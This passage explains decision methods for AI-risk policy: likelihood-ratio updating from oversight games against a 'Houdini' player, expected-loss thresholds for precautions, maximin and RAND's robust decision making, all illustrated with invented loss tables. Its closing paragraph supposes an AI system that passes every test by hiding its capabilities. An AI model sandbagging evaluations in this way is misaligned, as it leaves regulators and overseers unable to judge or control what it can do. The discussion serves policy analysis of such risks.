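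The ratio of these two chances, the likelihood ratio, is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. The minister's starting odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives about 0.33, which is a probability of 25%, so the games have raised the minister's estimate by five percentage points.

Five independent studies with this ratio would raise the estimate from 20% to about 51%. If they all shared the same simplifications, the last four might add almost nothing. A single more realistic test would raise the estimate from 20% to 67% if it had an 80% chance of showing failure when oversight was going to fail and only a 10% chance otherwise.

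Both methods depend on judgement. Ord and colleagues' formula requires estimates of the chance that the model is sound and of the risk if it is not. The likelihood method requires a starting probability and two guesses about how often the games would give this result. The likelihood method suits the oversight games better, because it is easier to say whether a win for the Houdini would be surprising than to interpret the games' percentages as real probabilities. The formula suits a company's safety case, where the regulator mainly has to decide how far to trust a low risk estimate.

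### When the exact weight matters

A government should often do the same thing whether the risk is 9.5% or 14%. Suppose a precaution always works and costs $10 billion, which is 1% of the $1 trillion loss it would prevent. On average it pays for itself if the risk is above 1%. The expected loss is $95 billion at a 9.5% risk and $140 billion at 14%, so the government should take the precaution either way.

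The choice changes if the precaution costs 12% of the loss, because it is then worth buying at a risk of 14% but not at 9.5%. It also changes if the precaution costs 1% of the loss but works only one time in ten, because the risk then has to be above 10% to justify buying it. In that case, the minister would probably learn more by finding out how well the precaution works than by refining the risk estimate.

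*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. Like people assessing AI now, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. When a decision cannot wait, doing nothing is also a choice, and rough estimates may be the only ones available.

The usual objection is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel out. The objection is also weaker for AI, where the disputed estimates are often around 10%, not one in a trillion.

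### Choosing without a probability

When people cannot agree even roughly on the probabilities, they can still compare how each policy would turn out under different assumptions. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for three policies.

| Policy | Oversight works | Oversight works only on weaker systems | Oversight mostly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on advanced AI | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
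| Licences in stages, with tests at each stage | 20 | 50 | 400 |
| A long ban | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the ban, which never costs more than $300 billion. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the model.

The main objection to the rule is that it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. It would still require the ban if there were a one in a million chance that oversight would mostly fail, even though licences would then almost certainly cost at least $250 billion less. The rule is more reasonable when the worst outcome is plausible and permanent, and avoiding it costs little.

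Robust decision making is a method, developed at the American research institute RAND Corporation, for finding a policy that does reasonably well under many different assumptions. Analysts run models thousands of times, varying the inputs and the form of the model, to find the conditions under which a promising policy fails. They try to improve the policy for those conditions. They often measure how much worse each policy does than the best available one under each set of assumptions.

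In the table, licences are never more than $100 billion worse than the best policy, while the ban can be $300 billion worse and having no limits can be $700 billion worse. Licences are therefore the robust choice, and the analysts might try to improve them by adding a rule that stops development if oversight starts to fail.

The main objection is that the result depends on which possibilities the analysts include. Suppose they add a case in which an AI system passes every test by hiding what it can do. Licences then cost $1,000 billion, the same as having no limits, while the ban still costs $300 billion. Licences can now be $700 billion worse than the best policy, and the ban becomes the robust choice. Thousands of runs would not have revealed this if the analysts had assumed in every model that the tests work.
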